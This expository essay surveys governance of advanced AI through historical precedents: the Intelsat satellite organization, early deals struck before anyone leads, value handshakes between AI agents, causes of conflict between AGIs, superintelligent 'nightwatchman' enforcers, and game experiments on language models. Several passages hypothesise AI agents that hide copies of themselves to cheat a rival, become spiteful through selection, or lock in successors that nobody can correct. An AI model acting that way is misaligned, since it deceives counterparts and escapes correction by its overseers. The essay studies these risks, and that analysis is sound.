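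### Intelsat's temporary terms

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a satellite organization as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Forethought is a research institute that studies how to prepare for such AI. Its essay *How to Make the Future Better* gives a reason to want a joint project, which is that even a democracy that dominated the world might turn autocratic once it no longer needed people's labour.

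The United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries, although it could have built a global satellite network alone. Votes depended on use of the system, so the United States began with 60.1 per cent, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share above half. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members. For some, such as budgets and launches, 8.5 per cent was enough after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the United States could pass these decisions with their support and the Europeans could only delay them.

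The United States got early control in return for promising to negotiate permanent terms later, and it kept the promise. The agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from an American company.

The American promise in Intelsat was fairly easy to keep because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. A country that led in AGI might see its lead grow, and Forethought concedes that it would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. On Powell's argument, it would also be less willing to honour the trade. Intelsat was also a bargain among allies, and the Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival system in 1971. Forethought leaves open how to enforce commitments if one member gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to impose its will on everyone else.

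### Deals made before anyone is ahead

Rivals may find it easier to share while neither knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines that the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both value every tenfold increase equally, this gamble is worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each 5,000. Both would prefer the split unless one side's chance of winning exceeded about 92 per cent.

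This large gain depends on how the parties value resources. An agent that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from insurance. It would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, so, as in Fearon's model, only the damage from a fight would give it a reason to accept 5,000. An AI system built to produce as much as possible of something might well be such an agent.

Spain and Portugal made an early deal at Tordesillas in 1494, within fifteen months of Columbus's return from the Caribbean. They agreed on a line down the Atlantic, with new lands to the west going to Spain and those to the east to Portugal. Columbus still believed that he had reached Asia, and nobody had a map of what the treaty divided. The crowns had not said where the line ran on the far side of the world, so in 1529 they needed a second treaty about the Moluccas, the islands where cloves grew. Nobody asked the people who already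 lived in the Americas, and France, England and the Netherlands never accepted the division.

An agreement about the stars could fail in the same ways. Forethought suggests limiting the first agreement to resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and committing the parties to negotiate again. It cites the Antarctic Treaty, which let any voting state call for a review after 30 years, and thinks this may have made the treaty possible. No state has called for that review, but Antarctica's minerals were still not worth fighting over when the 30 years ended. Forethought admits that a party that had become much stronger would dictate the new terms, and that both sides might race for a better position as the deadline approached.

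The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a more detailed proposal in July 2026, in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. The delay is meant to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

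A supplement to the scenario proposes lasting property rights over resources in space, which people could eventually sell. Critics object that this would make present inequality permanent, because whoever was rich when AGI arrived could buy other people's galaxies. If energy determines how long a mind can keep running, the people who sold theirs would die much sooner. Forethought cites a precedent from the 1990s, when Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold theirs almost at once for very little.

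A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would block trades that both sides wanted. Governments could also hold back most of the resources. One option in the supplement is to hand out a tenth now, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium. This would avoid the permanence of the Status Quo at the Holy Sepulchre, where communities too poor to pay Ottoman dues lost places that they never recovered. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the premise of the debate, arguing that human property rights are unlikely to survive superintelligence because humanity itself may not survive it.

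### One successor for two agents

AI agents might be able to reach agreements in ways that have never been available to kings or governments. In a *value handshake*, two agents build a successor that serves both their goals in an agreed proportion, then hand control to it.

Suppose A wants to build telescopes, B wants to plant gardens, and they dispute 100 stars, half of them bright and half dim. A can build two telescopes at a bright star and one at a dim star, while B can plant one garden at a bright star and two at a dim star. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of what the stars could support.

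| | Telescopes for A | Gardens for B |
|---|---|---|
| War (average result) | 72 | 48 |
| Treaty that splits each kind of star 60–40 | 90 | 60 |
| Successor that uses 60 stars for A and 40 for B | 110 | 80 |

The successor does best because it builds telescopes at all the bright stars and ten of the dim ones, and plants gardens at the rest. A and B could get the same result by trading under the treaty, but each would have to trust the other to keep to it, whereas after a handshake neither of them is left to break the deal.

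The agents would have to define "60–40" carefully. If all the stars were alike and the successor counted each telescope as 0.6 and each garden as 0.4, it would build only telescopes.

Brčko is perhaps the nearest human equivalent, since a single district government exercises the powers of its two owners. But arbitrators designed that arrangement, and foreign troops were nearby when it began. Two agents with no authority above them would face the problem of Japan's southern court, which gave up the imperial regalia in 1392 and never got its promised turn on the throne. One agent might shut itself down, for example, and lose out because its rival had kept a hidden copy of itself.

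### Why capable agents might still fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask why rational agents would ever end up with an outcome that they all like less than some alternative. They take two of their three main causes, private information and the commitment problem, from Fearon. The third is miscoordination, for instance when each agent expects the other to give way. Their full list includes indivisibility only as a problem for agents that cannot draw lots.

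AI agents might overcome the first two causes more easily than people can. An agent could let a rival inspect a copy of it. If this would expose a military secret, each side could send a copy to examine the other's copy and report back only what the bargain required.

But agents may become able to start a destructive war before they can design a trustworthy successor. Even those that can design one may not risk taking the time while a rival pulls ahead. Some agents may also be too complex to check, if the only way to find out whether they would fight is to run simulations that need a lot of computing power. The first two problems apply to the early years of advanced AI, when Forethought wants the great powers to make their deal.

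Even with better inspection, AIs could still make incompatible commitments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, before either can see what the other has done. The demands add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down. Each AI could have promised to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But it might make an unconditional demand instead, for fear that the other would exploit such a promise by asking for more.

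The Center proposes a *safe Pareto improvement* as a remedy, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In one of its examples, two agents cannot agree on the values of a successor, and one of them is set to trigger a doomsday device if the talks fail. Both would do better to agree beforehand that failed talks will lead to an ordinary struggle for control instead. They keep their original demands and need not agree on what is fair. But an agent that expects a milder conflict may demand more, and its rival may then refuse to take part.

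More skill at making commitments could even increase the losses from conflict, because agents might carry out threats more often. Clifton and colleagues also worry that selection could favor spite. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its chances of being selected by harming an opponent, even if it also loses something itself. Spite would narrow the bargaining range, because a spiteful agent counts some of the other side's losses as gains.

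### Steady power, later turns and inspection

Danzig and Schleswig-Holstein show how a settlement can fail once one side is confident it can take everything. AI could shift power faster than rearmament did in the 1930s, especially if AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Forethought suggests that two powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches. They might even stay vulnerable to attack, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missile defences. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single breach is decisive, and Forethought fears that a country could build a decisive technology in secret. Unequal power would matter less if defence were much easier than attack, as it may be between stars.

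In the handover calculation, the prospect of later turns makes it worthwhile to leave office, and AI agents might value the distant future more than politicians do. But an agent with a decisive advantage could refuse to give anyone else a later turn, and a star's fuel can't be used twice. Distance also makes cheating slow to detect. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) imagines a deal in which Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each spend some resources on what the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the deal for about two million years before he finds out.

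Inspection looks more promising. Observers in Antarctica can report only what they find at a station, but an agent with a copy of its rival could test the copy in thousands of invented situations. The agent would still need to know that the copy was genuine and that the original had not changed since. Forethought raises a similar doubt about AI systems that a country would build to punish itself for breaking a treaty, since the other side would have to verify what those systems would do.

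The more firmly a settlement binds, the harder it is to renegotiate. A successor that nobody can alter will not break the settlement, but nobody can correct its mistakes either. Intelsat's members, by contrast, replaced their first terms after nine years. A value handshake could include a date for a review, though the original parties would no longer exist to take part in it.

### A guarantor on every probe

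Between galaxies, the missing condition is a guarantor stronger than the parties. Earl's case suggests that even a willing guarantor would arrive too late, and nearby galaxies might prefer to look after their own defences. Forethought therefore takes up an idea from the *AI 2040* supplement, that every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and enforces contracts.

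The nightwatchman would stay stronger than anyone in the colony the probe founded. It would enforce a short universal code against seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop any new probe that did not carry its own nightwatchman. People in different star systems could ask their nightwatchmen to enforce a contract, which would make Earl's trade with Andy possible. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

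Such a guarantor would be present locally and would have the force that the League of Nations lacked in Danzig. If the design worked, it would also have none of the loyalties that Greece and Turkey had in Cyprus.

Forethought worries that the code would be very hard to change, so a bad one might last indefinitely. It also points out that even a short code needs difficult definitions. According to a comment on *AI 2040*, the supplement says it might take serious thought by a superintelligence to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery. Forethought is also concerned that surveillance would have to cover at least the making of superweapons and spacecraft, and perhaps every large factory.

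A design flaw is another danger. Suppose any one design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If every nightwatchman uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail together. With 100 independent designs, they will almost certainly not all fail, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. Using different designs is safer if a failure ruins only one star system, but much more dangerous if one rogue nightwatchman could destroy everything.

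The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had moved the galaxies out of one another's reach. But Forethought's support depends on strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow code, and it would probably oppose the idea otherwise.

The proposal also needs an earlier settlement on Earth, because a nightwatchman could uphold an agreement among the powers but could not produce one. Everyone able to launch a probe would have to accept the code and the nightwatchman's design before the first probe left, and somebody would have to stop those who refused. The United Nations had a detailed plan for Jerusalem in 1948 but no way to put it into effect.

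### Do language models take turns?

Researchers have tested whether today's AI systems take turns without being made to. A common test is Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but have different favourites. In the version used by *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a player gets 10 points if both choose its favourite, 7 if both choose the other's, and nothing if their choices differ. Players who alternate between the two favourites average 8.5 points each. Earlier experiments found that people who play the game repeatedly tend to alternate.

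In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play against a simple program that alternated between the two players' favourites, starting with GPT-4's. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every round, which with the payoffs above would earn it 5 points a round instead of 8.5. The researchers changed the prompts and the payoffs, but GPT-4 still did not alternate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that GPT-4 could predict the program's alternation when asked. Asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own improved its coordination, so its difficulty was in using the prediction.

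GPT-4 is several generations old, and later models vary widely. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had pairs of models play the game repeatedly. By the last rounds, Llama 3.1 was still largely uncoordinated, GPT-4o did moderately well and Claude 3.5 was nearly perfect. But this measure counts only whether the two players chose the same option, so a pair in which one player always gave way would also score perfectly.

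*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) shows even more clearly why we need to look at who gives way. One of its games, Snowdrift, is like two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom would rather the other shovelled. When the models could not send messages, both agents switched their choice every round in 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents and 526 of 599 pairs of Granite agents. Only 12 per cent of these Qwen pairs and 20 per cent of these Granite pairs actually took turns. In the rest, the agents switched in step, as if both drivers shovelled and then both waited.

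Communication can fix such problems. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) follows two agents through 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Without messages, one agent cheated in round 6 to test the other. Their moves then stopped matching, with one forgiving while the other retaliated, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperation. In another game, this time with messages, both cheated in rounds 16 and 17 but agreed to stop in round 18. These are single games, chosen to illustrate the agents' reasoning. Messages were less useful in Battle of the Sexes, where *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that coordination between Llama 4 Maverick agents improved modestly over the rounds without messages and declined slightly with them.

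AI agents' failures to coordinate are weak evidence about far more capable agents, because better reasoning could fix them. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents which learn from one another's moves and plan ahead can reach a stable pattern of play in a repeated game. Agents that look only one move ahead should generally fail to sustain turn-taking, or any other pattern that depends on later rewards. A harder problem may be that rival AI systems would probably come from different developers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models.

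As with the experiments on people, success in these games would not show that an agent would hand over real power, because a turn brings only points. A more useful experiment would let the player whose turn it was change the rules or weaken its partner, as Azali did in Comoros, and then test whether it still handed over the next turn.
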